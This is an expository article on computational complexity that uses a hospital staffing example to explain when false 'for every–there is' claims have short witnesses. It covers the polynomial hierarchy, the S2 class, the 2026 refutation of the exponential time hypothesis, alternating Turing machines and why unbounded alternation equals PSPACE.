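# Quantifier alternation and claims whose flaws have no short witness

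## Claims, flaws and short witnesses

Computational complexity theory is the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the time and memory a computer needs to solve them. It also classifies claims by the kind of evidence that can settle them. The claim that 91 is prime is false, and anyone who can multiply can confirm this from the equation 7 × 13 = 91. Other false claims are harder to refute. Engineers, planners and regulators often assert that for every situation there is an adequate response, such as another route for the current when any power line fails, or a good reply to any move by an opponent. Such a claim is false if some situation has no adequate response, so a critic must identify that situation and also rule out every response to it.

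Here, a *flaw* is a fact that makes a claim false. Some flaws have short evidence that a machine can check quickly, and some apparently do not. Distinguishing them exactly requires a definition of "quickly".

### Fast procedures and checkers

A procedure runs in polynomial time if it takes at most a constant multiple of some fixed power of its input length n, such as n² or n³, in steps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* illustrates the idea with two old methods from arithmetic. Euclid's algorithm tests whether two numbers share a factor by repeatedly taking remainders, and it needs at most about five remainders for each decimal digit. Trial division looks for a number's factors by trying every smaller number in turn, so each extra digit multiplies the work by ten. For 400-digit numbers, Euclid's algorithm needs about 2,000 remainders, while trial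 division needs around 10⁴⁰⁰ divisions. Only Euclid's algorithm runs in polynomial time. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that some polynomial-time procedure solves. The convention is rough, since a procedure that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps also counts as fast, but it has been useful to the field.

Many problems seem to lie outside P although their solutions are easy to recognise. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. No known method is significantly faster than trying all groups of 300, and there are far too many groups to try. But a computer can check a proposed list of 300 names by looking up only 44,850 pairs.

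The list of names is a *witness*: a string of polynomial length that confirms a statement. The procedure that looks up the pairs is a *checker*, which decides in polynomial time whether a proposed piece of evidence does what its author claims for it. The class NP (for "nondeterministic polynomial time") contains the problems whose yes-answers have witnesses. In symbols, a problem is in NP if there are a checker R and a polynomial p such that, for every input x,

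the answer for x is yes ⇔ there is a y of length at most p(|x|) such that R(x, y).

The definition requires that every true statement have a witness the checker accepts, and that no string make the checker accept a false one. The same checker must also work for all inputs. Otherwise the definition would be trivial, because for any single true statement, a program that always prints yes would qualify as a checker.

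Edmonds (1965), in *Minimum Partition of a Matroid Into Independent Subsets*, described much the same arrangement as a relation between two people. A supervisor orders an assistant to find certain information, then uses it "with ease" to verify the result with mathematical certainty. Edmonds added that the assistant's search might still be prohibitively long, so a witness that makes a statement easy to check may itself be hard to find.

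### Claims that one example refutes

Take the claim that a certain program never crashes, or more exactly, that it does not crash within its first million steps on any input of up to 1,000 characters. No one could try all those inputs. But if the claim is false, there is an input that crashes the program, and a sceptic can send it to the programmer, who runs the program and watches it crash. The flaw has a witness. (The limit on steps is there for a reason: no checker could quickly confirm a crash that comes only after a century of computing.)

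Claims of this sort make up the class coNP. They have the form "for every y, R(x, y)", with y again of polynomial length, and a single y that fails the test refutes them. The standard example is the claim that a logical formula is valid, meaning true under every assignment of "true" and "false" to its variables. A formula with n variables has 2ⁿ assignments, and one that makes the formula false is enough to refute the claim.

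For problems in NP, a true statement has a witness, and for problems in coNP, a false one does. A few problems have witnesses on both sides. The number 7 confirms that 91 has a divisor between 2 and 10. The factorisation 91 = 7 × 13 confirms that 91 has no divisor between 2 and 6, because both factors are prime, a number has only one prime factorisation, and primality can be checked in polynomial time. Edmonds found another case, in which the task is to divide the columns of a matrix into as few linearly independent groups as possible, meaning that no column is a combination of the others in its group. The claim that fewer groups won't suffice concerns every possible division, but Edmonds proved that a single set of columns can always establish it. For example, if seven of the columns span only three dimensions, each group can hold at most three of them, so two groups cannot hold all seven.

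It is not known whether every coNP claim has a short proof that can be checked quickly. If they all do, NP and coNP are the same class. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry, the two are widely believed to be different, and most of what theorists say about flaws without short witnesses depends on that belief or a stronger one.

### The hospital rota

Consider a hospital with 200 nurses and a list of shifts. Each shift needs certain qualifications, and some pairs of shifts clash, so that one nurse cannot work both. The manager makes a claim: *for every set of ten absent nurses there is a rota that covers all shifts.*

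A computer can easily check one rota against one set of absences by looking for uncovered shifts, clashes, missing qualifications and absent nurses who are still listed. If x is a set of ten absent nurses, y is a rota and R(x, y) means "rota y works when the nurses in x are away", the manager's claim is "for every x there is a y such that R(x, y)". This is called a *∀∃ claim*, after the logical symbols for its two quantifiers, ∀ ("for every") and ∃ ("there is").

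The order of the quantifiers matters. Let x and y be single bits. "For every x there is a y different from x" is true because y may depend on x, so y can be 1 when x is 0, and 0 when x is 1. "There is a y different from every x" is false because y must be fixed in advance, and x may be the same bit. Swapping the quantifiers in the manager's promise makes it far stronger, since a single rota must then work despite any ten absences. The hospital could keep that promise by putting eleven qualified nurses on every shift that needs one, but few hospitals can afford this. The stronger claim always implies the weaker, and sometimes both are true. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry gives "for every x₁ there is an x₂ such that x₁ or x₂ is true" as a true ∀∃ formula, and it stays true after the swap because setting x₂ to "true" works for either value of x₁.

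Now suppose that the manager is wrong. The negation of the claim is "there is a set of ten absent nurses such that every rota fails". This is an *∃∀ claim*, which contains its own "for every", so a critic who sends the manager ten names has not yet refuted anything. If the manager replies with a working rota, that rota is a witness that the challenge failed. If the manager searches for a week and finds no working rota, there may be none, or one may exist but be hard to find. The sceptic who sent the crashing input did not have this problem, because the programmer only had to run the program to check it.

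The manager is no better off when the claim is true. There are about 2.2 × 10¹⁶ ways to choose ten nurses out of 200, and the obvious proof supplies a rota for each. A computer that dealt with a million sets per second would need roughly 700 years. (Strictly, the number of ways to choose *ten* nurses grows only as a polynomial in the size of the staff. Theorists therefore treat the number of absences as part of the input, so that it can grow with the hospital.)

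The same difficulty arises outside hospitals. Fortnow (2005), in *Beyond NP*, recounts how Albert Meyer and Larry Stockmeyer encountered it in 1972 with the claim that a logical formula has no shorter equivalent. Neither that problem nor its complement appears to be in NP, so neither the claim nor its negation seems to have a short witness.

### Why the missing half is hard to supply

Often a critic can give a short reason why no rota works. The ten absent nurses may include everyone qualified for intensive care. Or only three nurses may remain for four shifts that all clash with one another. If only qualifications matter and each nurse works at most one shift, a short reason of this kind always exists.

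When any two shifts may clash, a rota can be impossible for other reasons. Suppose there are still three nurses, each qualified for everything, and six shifts. Five of the shifts form a ring in which each clashes with its two neighbours, and the sixth clashes with all five. No four shifts all clash with one another, so the argument from the last paragraph does not apply, but there is still no possible rota. Two nurses cannot cover the ring, because they would have to alternate around it and five is odd. The ring therefore needs all three nurses, which leaves nobody for the sixth shift. This proof is also short, but it differs from the previous one, and larger sets of clashing shifts need other proofs. These examples do not settle whether some more general kind of short proof could cover every case.

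Complexity theorists approach that question with *reductions*. A reduction from one problem to another is a polynomial-time translation of the inputs that preserves the answer. For example, the problem of colouring a map with three colours so that no two neighbouring countries match can be reduced to the problem of finding a rota. Each country becomes a shift, each pair of neighbours becomes a pair of clashing shifts, and the three colours become three nurses. A rota then exists exactly when the map has a colouring. Any fast method for finding rotas would therefore give a fast method for colouring maps, and any short proof that no rota exists would also prove that the map has no colouring.

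Map colouring is a *complete* problem for NP: it belongs to NP, and every other problem in NP reduces to it. Leonid Levin and Stephen Cook independently made the surprising discovery that such problems exist. In *The Complexity of Theorem-Proving Procedures* (1971), Cook showed how to describe the whole run of a checking machine with a logical formula. Its variables represent the symbol on each square of the machine's tape, the position of the reading head and the machine's state at each step. Its clauses require that the run start from the given input, follow the machine's rules and end in acceptance. Some assignment of values to the variables makes the formula true exactly when the machine can accept. Satisfiability, the question of whether any assignment makes a given formula true, is therefore complete for NP. A year later Richard Karp published a list of 21 complete problems from many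 parts of mathematics, and tens of thousands are now known.

Suppose a ward has thirteen interchangeable nurses and its shifts encode a map. Any ten absences leave three nurses, so the manager's claim is false exactly when the map has no three-colouring, and a checker learns nothing from the names of the ten. If every such flaw had a short witness, every coNP claim would have a short proof and NP would equal coNP. Unless NP equals coNP, no single checker can confirm every flaw in ∀∃ claims from short evidence. Many particular flaws still have short proofs, including the one in the ring of shifts.

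The condition remains unproved, and recent events give some reason for caution about such conditions. Until October 2026 many researchers relied on the exponential time hypothesis, which says that satisfiability for formulas with three variables per clause takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c > 0, where n is the number of variables. OpenAI then announced a faster algorithm, which takes roughly 2^(n·log log n/√(log n)) steps. As Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), this is still far from polynomial, and it doesn't help with problems such as finding the shortest tour through a list of cities, because the reductions to satisfiability add too many variables. In November Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, which Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) describes as the algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. Neither result decides whether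 NP equals coNP. Fortnow wrote in December 2026 that he believes P and NP differ but expects no proof in his lifetime, "by man or machine". Proving that NP and coNP differ would be harder still, since it would also prove that P and NP differ. If P equaled NP, NP would equal coNP, because a fast procedure for a problem also answers the opposite question.

A ∀∃ claim like the manager's therefore raises two practical questions. The first is when a flaw has a witness that a critic can present to settle the argument. The second is what else could convince a checker with limited time when there is no witness, and what burden this would place on the people who must supply it.

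## The polynomial hierarchy: claims with two or more quantifiers

The manager's claim has two quantifiers, and ordinary planning questions can have more. Suppose the hospital can hire fifty temporary nurses before the winter. Its board wants to know whether there is a choice of fifty such that, for every set of ten absences, there is a rota covering all shifts. This question has the form ∃∀∃. Complexity theorists sort such questions by how many times they switch between ∃ and ∀ and by which comes first.

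Neighbouring quantifiers of the same kind count as one block, since "for every x and every x′" is just a statement about every pair. A problem belongs to the class Σₖ if there are a checker R and a polynomial p such that, for every input x,

the answer for x is yes ⇔ ∃y₁ ∀y₂ ∃y₃ … Qyₖ R(x, y₁, …, yₖ),

where each y has length at most p(|x|), and the last quantifier Q is ∃ if k is odd and ∀ if k is even. The class Πₖ has the same definition with ∀ in first place. So Σ₁ is NP and Π₁ is coNP. The manager's claim is a Π₂ statement, the critic's denial of it is a Σ₂ statement, and the board's question belongs to Σ₃. Each class contains both classes of the level below, because one can always add a quantifier over a string that the checker ignores. All the levels together make up the polynomial hierarchy. The number k must stay fixed for a given problem. If the number of alternations grows with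 the input, the problem may lie outside every level, though it still lies in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory.

### Minimal formulas and oracles

Larry Stockmeyer, a graduate student at MIT, and his adviser, Albert Meyer, were led to the hierarchy by a question about minimal formulas, which are those with no shorter equivalent. The formula "a, or both a and b" is not minimal, because it is equivalent to "a". With two variables, equivalence can be checked on all four assignments. With a hundred variables, a critic can still write down a shorter formula, but its equivalence to the original is a claim about 2¹⁰⁰ assignments. Non-minimality is therefore a Σ₂ statement and minimality a Π₂ statement.

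Meyer and Stockmeyer described the situation using what theorists now call an *oracle*, an imaginary device that answers any question from a given class in one step. Whether two formulas differ is an NP question, since one assignment on which they disagree is a witness. A checker with an oracle for NP can therefore confirm that a formula is not minimal by taking a shorter formula as evidence and asking the oracle whether the two differ. NP^NP is the class of problems whose yes-answers have witnesses for such a checker. Repeating the step gives the oracle definition of the hierarchy, in which Σₖ₊₁ is NP with an oracle for Σₖ, and Πₖ₊₁ is coNP with the same oracle.

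The two definitions give the same classes. At the second level, if a statement has the form ∃y∀z R(x, y, z), then y is a witness for a checker with an NP oracle. The checker uses the oracle to test whether any z makes R fail, and accepts if the answer is no. Conversely, if a checker with an NP oracle accepts some witness, a longer witness can record the original one, the checker's whole run including the oracle's answers, and a witness for each yes answer. Each no answer means that every possible witness fails, and a single "for every" block covers all the no answers. The statement therefore has the form ∃∀. Stockmeyer and Celia Wrathall worked out the general case in two papers that appeared back to back in 1977.

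The hierarchy first appeared in a 1972 paper on a different problem, deciding whether two regular expressions (a kind of text pattern) are equivalent. Fortnow calls it one of the most influential papers in the field, though not so much for the result in its title. The paper also gave a complete problem for every level. For level k, the problem is to decide whether a quantified logical formula that starts with ∃ and has k blocks of quantifiers is true. The paper did not claim that these problems were natural, and natural ones took decades to accumulate. One on the third level concerns the VC dimension, which measures how rich a family of sets is. The dimension is at least d if there are d points such that, for every selection of them, some set in the family contains the selected points and none of the others. When a circuit describes the family, deciding whether the dimension is at least d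 is complete for Σ₃.

### If every flaw had a witness

The map-colouring example showed that some flaws in ∀∃ claims have no short witness unless NP equals coNP. The hierarchy gives a sharper result. Suppose that a single checker V can confirm that any false ∀∃ claim is false, given a suitable witness of polynomial length, and that V never accepts a true claim, whatever string it is given. Then NP equals coNP and every level of the hierarchy equals NP. The proof follows.

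1. Take any problem in Σ₂. The answer for x is yes exactly when ∃y∀z R(x, y, z).
2. The negation of that statement is a ∀∃ claim: for every y there is a z such that R(x, y, z) fails. So the answer for x is yes exactly when this ∀∃ claim is false.
3. By assumption, the ∀∃ claim is false exactly when V accepts some short string w. This w is then a witness for the yes-answer, so the problem is in NP. Hence Σ₂ lies in NP.
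4. Every coNP statement "for every z, R(x, z)" becomes a Σ₂ statement if one puts "there is a y" in front and lets R ignore y. So coNP lies in Σ₂, and therefore in NP.
5. If a problem is in NP, its complement is in coNP and so, by step 4, in NP. The problem itself is then in coNP. Hence NP equals coNP.
6. Now take a statement with more blocks, such as ∃y₁∀y₂∃y₃ R. Its last part, "there is a y₃", is an NP statement. Since NP equals coNP, one can rewrite it as "for every w", and this merges with the "for every y₂" before it. One then rewrites the merged block as "there is a v", which merges with "there is a y₁". A single ∃ remains, so the problem is in NP. The same procedure removes any fixed number of blocks.

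Theorists call this outcome a *collapse* of the hierarchy to NP. Each rewriting in step 6 can replace a polynomial bound with a larger one. The bound stays polynomial after a fixed number of rewritings, but it may not if the number of rewritings grows with the input. The argument therefore does not show that PSPACE would collapse too.

The proof doesn't restrict the form of the witness. It need not name ten nurses, and could be an algebraic identity or a kind of evidence nobody has thought of. Conversely, if NP = coNP, step 6 turns every Σ₂ problem into an NP problem, so every false ∀∃ claim has a witness. All these flaws therefore have witnesses if and only if NP = coNP.

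All six steps are proved. It is still only a conjecture that NP and coNP differ, as is the stronger claim that no level of the hierarchy equals the next. The stronger conjecture bears on what the manager could do with an oracle for NP. With one, a checker can confirm a flaw from the names of ten absent nurses, because the oracle decides whether a rota exists. If every true claim had evidence that this checker could confirm, Π₂ would lie in Σ₂. The two classes would then be equal, and by the same merging of blocks the whole hierarchy would collapse to its second level.

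The theorem concerns ∀∃ claims in general, but it does not apply to some large families of them. Calabro, Impagliazzo and Paturi (2012), in *On the Exact Complexity of Evaluating Quantified k-CNF*, studied claims of the form "for every x there is a y such that F(x, y)", where x and y are lists of true-or-false variables. F is a 3-CNF formula, a list of clauses that must all hold, each joining at most three variables or negated variables by "or". Suppose every clause contains at least one variable from x. Once a critic fixes x, every clause that x has not already satisfied contains at most two variables from y, so it works as an implication. For example, "y₁ or y₂" means that if y₁ is false, y₂ is true. If no y works, then for some variable in y, one chain of implications leads from "true" to "false" and another leads back. The critic submits x and the two chains, and a checker follows them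 link by link. The earlier argument that two nurses cannot alternate around a ring of five shifts was a chain of this kind.

Every flaw in this family therefore has a witness. Finding one may still be hard, since recognising the true claims in the family is coNP-complete. The argument fails when a clause contains three variables from y and none from x, because such a clause does not reduce to an implication between two variables.

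### One statement from each side

Between NP and the second level lies a class in which each side of a dispute has one short statement that settles it. Computational Complexity's *Complexity Class of the Week* (2002) describes the arrangement as a case before a judge. Two lawyers submit written arguments, one for yes and one for no, and neither sees the other's. A problem is in the class S₂ if there is a polynomial-time judge P such that

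- if the answer for x is yes, there is a y such that for every z, P(x, y, z) accepts;
- if the answer for x is no, there is a z such that for every y, P(x, y, z) rejects.

The judge's decisions form a huge table with a row for each argument y, a column for each argument z, a 1 wherever the judge accepts, and a 0 elsewhere. When the answer is yes, some row contains only 1s, and when it is no, some column contains only 0s. A table cannot have both, because the entry where the row and column cross would have to be both 1 and 0. A table can easily have neither, as when the judge accepts exactly if y = z, and a judge who produces such a table does not qualify.

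One example is the question of whether the smallest number of nurses that can cover next month's shifts is odd. Suppose that number is 41. A rota with 41 nurses is easy to check, but it does not show that 40 are too few. Two lawyers can settle the question if the yes-lawyer must submit a working rota with an odd number of nurses, the no-lawyer must submit one with an even number, and the judge rules for the lawyer whose rota uses fewer nurses. The yes-lawyer can then win with a 41-nurse rota, because any working rota with an even number of nurses needs at least 42.

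Ran Canetti defined S₂ in the mid-1990s, as did Russell and Sundaram (1995) independently in *Symmetric Alternation Captures BPP*. Both definitions grew out of research on randomised algorithms, and S₂ contains every problem that such an algorithm can solve in polynomial time with a small chance of error. Russell and Sundaram also proved that it contains every problem that a polynomial-time procedure can solve with successive queries to an NP oracle. Each side writes out the procedure's entire run, with a witness for every "yes" from the oracle. The judge finds the first difference between the two records, which must be an oracle answer because the procedure's rules determine everything else. The side that wrote "yes" there wins if its witness is valid and loses otherwise.

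In an S₂ problem the order of the quantifiers makes no difference, so "for every z there is a y that wins" is true exactly when "there is a y that wins against every z" is true. The order does matter in the manager's claim as it stands, because a rota that works for one set of absences usually fails for another. The manager could instead submit a program that produces a rota for any ten absences, and the critic could submit ten names. The judge would run the program on the names and check the rota. If a program of polynomial size could always find working rotas, this would put the manager's problem in S₂. Cai (2001), in *S_2^p ⊆ ZPP^NP*, credits Samik Sengupta with noticing the general version of this argument, which shows that if satisfiability has circuits of polynomial size, every Π₂ problem is in S₂ and the whole hierarchy collapses to S₂. Most theorists take this as a reason to doubt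 that such circuits exist. Hirsch and Volkovich (2025), in *Upper and Lower Bounds for the Linear Ordering Principle*, proved that the collapse would go further, to a subclass of S₂ in which both sides submit elements of an ordered set and the smaller one wins, much as in the example of the 41 nurses.

The main reason to think S₂ is smaller than Σ₂ is its symmetry. Swapping the lawyers turns any S₂ problem into its complement, so S₂ lies in both Σ₂ and Π₂. If S₂ equaled Σ₂, then Σ₂ would equal Π₂ and the hierarchy would collapse to the second level.

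Cai tightened this limit by proving that a randomised algorithm with an NP oracle can decide every S₂ problem without error in polynomial expected time. The algorithm keeps a short list of yes-arguments and uses the oracle to check whether any no-argument beats all of them. If none does, the answer is yes. Otherwise, it draws a random sample of the no-arguments that do and uses the oracle to look for a yes-argument that beats the whole sample. If there is none, the answer is no. If there is one, it very probably beats at least half of the remaining no-arguments, so the algorithm adds it to the list and starts again. This continues until so few no-arguments remain that the algorithm can test them one by one.

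The algorithm can answer yes without finding the argument that beats every reply. Fortnow (2025), in *Search versus Decision for S_2^P*, proved that finding this argument is as hard as any search problem in which a solution always exists and an NP oracle can check it. If finding it were no harder than deciding the case, every problem in both Σ₂ and Π₂ would have an error-free randomised algorithm that uses an NP oracle. The lawyers may therefore have a harder task than someone who only has to decide which of them is right.

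There is also evidence that S₂ is smaller than the overlap of Σ₂ and Π₂. Russell and Sundaram constructed an oracle that separates S₂ from the overlap for a restricted kind of machine, and Computational Complexity reported in 2002 that a construction by Harry Buhrman and Fortnow removes the restriction. These results only rule out proofs of equality that would apply unchanged to machines with any oracle, so they do not settle the question for machines without oracles.

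### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The theorem about witnesses assumes NP ≠ coNP and does not use the exponential time hypothesis (ETH). ETH is the hypothesis that 3-SAT (satisfiability for 3-CNF formulas) takes time exponential in the number n of variables. It supported different beliefs about how long it takes to find a solution or a flaw. A stronger version, SETH, concerns k-SAT, in which clauses can have up to k variables. SETH is the hypothesis that for every ε > 0 there is a k for which k-SAT cannot be solved in 2^((1−ε)n) steps.

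Both are false. OpenAI's algorithm solves k-SAT for every fixed k, not only 3-SAT, in 2^O(n·log log n/√(log n)) steps, apart from a factor polynomial in the size of the formula. The O stands for a constant factor that may depend on k. The algorithm also counts the satisfying assignments. The exponent is n divided by a quantity that grows very slowly but without limit, so it eventually falls below any fixed fraction of n. A Claude model at Anthropic had found the core of another such algorithm on 16 October without human input, according to Anthropic's *A 2^{o(n)} Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026).

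Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, explain one form of OpenAI's method with three switches and two rules, "1 or 2 is on" and "2 or 3 is on". Five of the eight settings obey both rules, but one cannot count them rule by rule, because the rules share switch 2. The method therefore replaces switch 2 in the second rule with a mixture, (1 − T) times switch 2 plus T times switch 3. At T = 1 the second rule mentions only switch 3, so the rules can be counted separately, giving 3 × 1 = 3 settings. In general the count is 5 − 2T, a straight line, so its value and slope at T = 1 are enough to recover the original count of 5 at T = 0. The full method applies this idea to large formulas, with curves of higher degree in place of the line. A different method in the same paper gives the best bound.

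This algorithm will never be of practical use in its present form. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the paper's own parameters that the version with the best bound is just exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. Dias and Lima traced the constants in the proof for formulas with at most a few clauses per variable, and found that it guarantees fewer than 2ⁿ steps only once the number of variables and clauses has more than a billion binary digits.

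The theoretical consequences are also smaller than the fall of a standard hypothesis might suggest. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) propose returning to a hypothesis that Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt published in 1990, which states that satisfiability on inputs of length L cannot be solved in 2^(L^(1−ε)) steps for any constant ε > 0. The new algorithms do not contradict it, because they divide the exponent by only about √(log n), which grows more slowly than any fixed positive power of n. Many lower bounds that relied on ETH still hold under the older hypothesis, with a slightly smaller exponent. *The Complexity of Choosing Parity Projections* (2026) proves its lower bounds under a still weaker assumption, that some NP problem cannot be solved in 2^(ℓ^ε) steps for every ε > 0, where ℓ is the input length.

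It is still unknown whether P equals NP and whether the hierarchy collapses. For every unsatisfiable 3-CNF formula, the record of the new algorithm's run is a proof of unsatisfiability of less than exponential length, but a witness must have polynomial length.

For ∀∃ claims, the refutation removed the support for one well-known lower bound. Calabro and colleagues had shown that, if SETH holds, no algorithm can evaluate ∀∃ 3-CNF formulas with n variables in 2^(cn) steps for any c < 1. Their proof turns an ordinary formula H with variables x into a ∀∃ formula. It adds clauses in new variables y that cannot all be satisfied together, but can be if any one clause from a designated group is dropped. Each clause of H is paired with a clause in this group, which applies exactly when x satisfies the clause of H. So if x satisfies all of H, no y satisfies the added clauses that apply, and otherwise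 some y does. The ∀∃ formula is therefore false exactly when H is satisfiable.

The construction needs only about 4√m new variables for a formula with m clauses. A preliminary step splits H into formulas whose number of clauses is proportional to n, so the number of new variables is small compared with n. An algorithm that decided ∀∃ formulas in 2^(cn) steps would therefore solve k-SAT almost as fast for every k. While SETH was still plausible, this was a reason to think that no such algorithm existed. Now that k-SAT has faster algorithms for every k, the reduction, though still correct, no longer gives a lower bound. That bound concerned the time needed to find a flaw and never showed that flaws lack short witnesses. The flaws in these formulas do have short witnesses, since an x that satisfies H is easy to check.

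Calabro and colleagues had themselves called the evidence weak because SETH was a strong assumption. Computational Complexity pointed out after the refutation that a false hypothesis can still have true consequences. A related hypothesis, that satisfiability for formulas with clauses of unlimited length requires nearly 2ⁿ steps, remains open according to Brunner and colleagues. That hypothesis alone does not restore the bound, because the 4√m extra variables are few only if H has far fewer than n² clauses, and the hard formulas might have more.

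*Beating Exhaustive Search for Quantified Boolean Formulas and Connections to Circuit Complexity*, by Santhanam and Williams, gives an algorithm for ∀∃ 3-CNF formulas that takes 2^(n − c√n) steps for some constant c > 0. For 10,000 variables, the exponent falls by 100c, which is much less than the savings the lost bound would have ruled out. A faster method for ordinary satisfiability does not obviously improve on this. Calabro and colleagues found that in the hardest ∀∃ formulas almost all the variables belong to the "for every" block. The obvious algorithm must then repeat the search for y for nearly 2ⁿ settings of x, so making each search faster saves little.

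## Alternating machines and why unbounded alternation equals PSPACE

Each level of the polynomial hierarchy allows a fixed number of quantifier blocks, but a plan made over many days can need more. Suppose some nurses call in sick each morning for d days, and the manager must draw up each day's rota before learning who will be absent the next day. No nurse may work more than a certain number of shifts over the d days, so today's rota limits tomorrow's. The manager claims that the hospital will cope, meaning that for every set of absences on day 1 there is a rota such that for every set of absences on day 2 there is a rota, and so on to day d. A checker can easily test a complete record of absences and rotas, but the claim has 2d quantifier blocks. Since d is part of the input, the definition does not place the problem on any fixed level.

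The problem does lie in PSPACE, which limits memory but not time. PSPACE contains exactly the problems expressible with polynomially many alternations. The proof uses an imaginary kind of computer.

### Alternating Turing machines

A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, reads and writes symbols on a tape according to fixed rules. Its *configuration* at any moment consists of the tape's contents, the position of the reading head and the machine's internal state. Each configuration of an ordinary machine has at most one successor, but a nondeterministic machine allows several, so its possible runs form a tree. A nondeterministic machine accepts if at least one branch ends in acceptance, and Fortnow suggests that "existential machine" would be a better name for it. An NP witness in effect specifies the choices that lead to an accepting branch.

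In *Alternation* (1981), which combined two conference papers from 1976, Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer added the other quantifier. An *alternating Turing machine* has two kinds of states, existential and universal, and each configuration takes its kind from its state. One finds the machine's answer by labelling the tree from the leaves upward:

- a leaf gets "yes" if the machine halts there in an accepting state, and "no" if it halts in a rejecting state;
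- an existential configuration gets "yes" if at least one of its successors has "yes";
- a universal configuration gets "yes" if all its successors have "yes".

The machine accepts if the starting configuration gets "yes". (The 1981 definition also has states that reverse an answer, but the paper proves that they add no power. It deals with branches that never end by adding a step counter that cuts them off.)

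In *Alternation*, Van der Meyden (2014) uses an alternating machine to decide whether a formula is minimal, the problem that led Meyer and Stockmeyer to the polynomial hierarchy. The machine branches universally over all shorter formulas and then existentially over all assignments. It evaluates the original formula and the shorter one on the chosen assignment and accepts if their values differ.

This machine switches between existential and universal states only once. Chandra and colleagues showed that Σₖ contains exactly the problems that alternating machines solve in polynomial time if they start in an existential state and switch at most k − 1 times on any branch. Without the limit on switches, a machine can alternate at every step.

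Running time here means the length of the longest branch, although a tree with short branches can still have exponentially many of them. *Alternation*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Massachusetts, explains the machine more intuitively as a game. White, who wants the machine to accept, chooses the successor of each existential configuration, and Black, who wants it to reject, chooses the successor of each universal one. The machine accepts exactly when White can force acceptance however Black plays.

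### Walking the tree with little memory

To show that alternating polynomial time lies in PSPACE, we need an ordinary procedure that uses polynomial memory to label the starting configuration. Writing down the whole tree would take far too much memory. If a machine runs for 300 steps with two choices at each, the tree has 2³⁰⁰ branches, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

The procedure instead follows one branch at a time. It takes the first choice at every configuration until it reaches a leaf, then passes the leaf's answer up to the configuration above. If an existential configuration receives a "yes", or a universal one receives a "no", it passes that answer up at once. Otherwise the procedure tries the next successor. If no successors remain, an existential configuration passes up "no" and a universal one passes up "yes".

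The procedure only has to keep track of its current position in the tree. It could store every configuration on the current branch, but for a machine that runs for t steps, this takes memory proportional to t². Van der Meyden explains that it is enough to record the choices made along the branch, because the procedure can recompute any configuration by starting again from the input. This reduces the total memory to an amount proportional to t. In the example, the record takes 300 bits.

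For the manager's claim, the same walk stores one set of absences and one rota for each day, so its memory grows only in proportion to d. Its running time grows much faster, because ten absences a day among 200 nurses allow about 5 × 10³² possible sequences of absences over two days.

### The midpoint game

For the other direction, take any ordinary machine that solves a yes-or-no problem with polynomial memory. We need an alternating machine that reaches the same answer in polynomial time, even though the original machine may take exponentially many steps.

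Suppose m bits are enough to write down any configuration of the original machine, so it has at most 2^m configurations. A run that ends cannot repeat a configuration, since the machine would then loop forever, so the run takes fewer than 2^m steps. We can also make the machine erase its tape before accepting, which leaves a single accepting configuration. The problem is now to decide whether the machine gets from the start to that configuration within 2^m steps.

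White claims that it does and names the configuration halfway through the run. Black chooses which half to challenge. White must then name the configuration in the middle of that half, and so on. The disputed stretch halves each round, so after m rounds it is at most one step long, and the alternating machine can check it directly against the original machine's rules.

If the original machine accepts, White wins by always naming the true midpoint. If it does not, at least one of the two halves is impossible whichever midpoint White names, and Black wins by always choosing an impossible half. Each of the m rounds takes about m steps, so the game takes about m² steps. With m = 100, the players settle a dispute about a run of up to 10³⁰ steps in 100 rounds, and White writes 10,000 bits in total.

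The theorem says that White can beat every Black when the claim is true. A single win is much weaker evidence. White could defend a false claim with a sequence of 2¹⁰⁰ steps of which only one breaks the rules, and a Black who chose halves at random would reach that step with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰. A Black who knows the real run always finds an error by challenging the first half when White's midpoint is wrong and the second half when it is right. But knowing the real run may mean computing it, which can take exponential time. (Interactive proofs, in which the checker asks random questions, do without a skilled Black.)

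Chandra and colleagues adapted the halving from Walter Savitch's theorem about nondeterministic machines. The game works for those machines too, because it allows a configuration to have more than one successor. A deterministic procedure can search the game's tree using memory at most proportional to the square of the nondeterministic machine's. The square of a polynomial is a polynomial, so letting PSPACE machines guess does not enlarge the class. The P versus NP question is whether guessing helps a machine limited to polynomial *time*.

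### Quantified Boolean formulas

A *quantified Boolean formula* is a logical formula with a quantifier for each of its variables, so it is simply true or false. For example:

∃a ∀b ∃c (a ∨ b) ∧ (¬b ∨ c) ∧ (¬a ∨ b ∨ ¬c)

The symbols ∨, ∧ and ¬ mean "or", "and" and "not", and each variable is 0 (false) or 1 (true). In the game, White sets a, then Black sets b, then White sets c. White wins if all three clauses hold. The table gives the result for every assignment, and a failing clause if there is one.

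| a | b | c = 0 | c = 1 | Does some c work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | a ∨ b fails | a ∨ b fails | no |
| 0 | 1 | ¬b ∨ c fails | true | yes |
| 1 | 0 | true | ¬a ∨ b ∨ ¬c fails | yes |
| 1 | 1 | ¬b ∨ c fails | true | yes |

The last column shows whether there is a c that works for each choice of a and b. To satisfy "for every b", both rows with the same a must have "yes". The rows with a = 0 fail because the one with b = 0 has "no", and the rows with a = 1 pass. The formula is therefore true, and White wins by setting a = 1 and then copying Black's b into c.

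White needs to see b before choosing c. If the quantifiers were ∃a ∃c ∀b, the formula would be false, because Black could set b = 0 when a = 0 and set b to the opposite of c when a = 1.

The walk described earlier, trying 0 before 1, examines five of the eight assignments. Both values of c fail when a and b are 0, so it rejects a = 0 without trying b = 1. With a = 1 and b = 0, it succeeds at c = 0 and skips c = 1. It then sets b = 1 and tries both values of c. At each point it stores three bits besides the formula.

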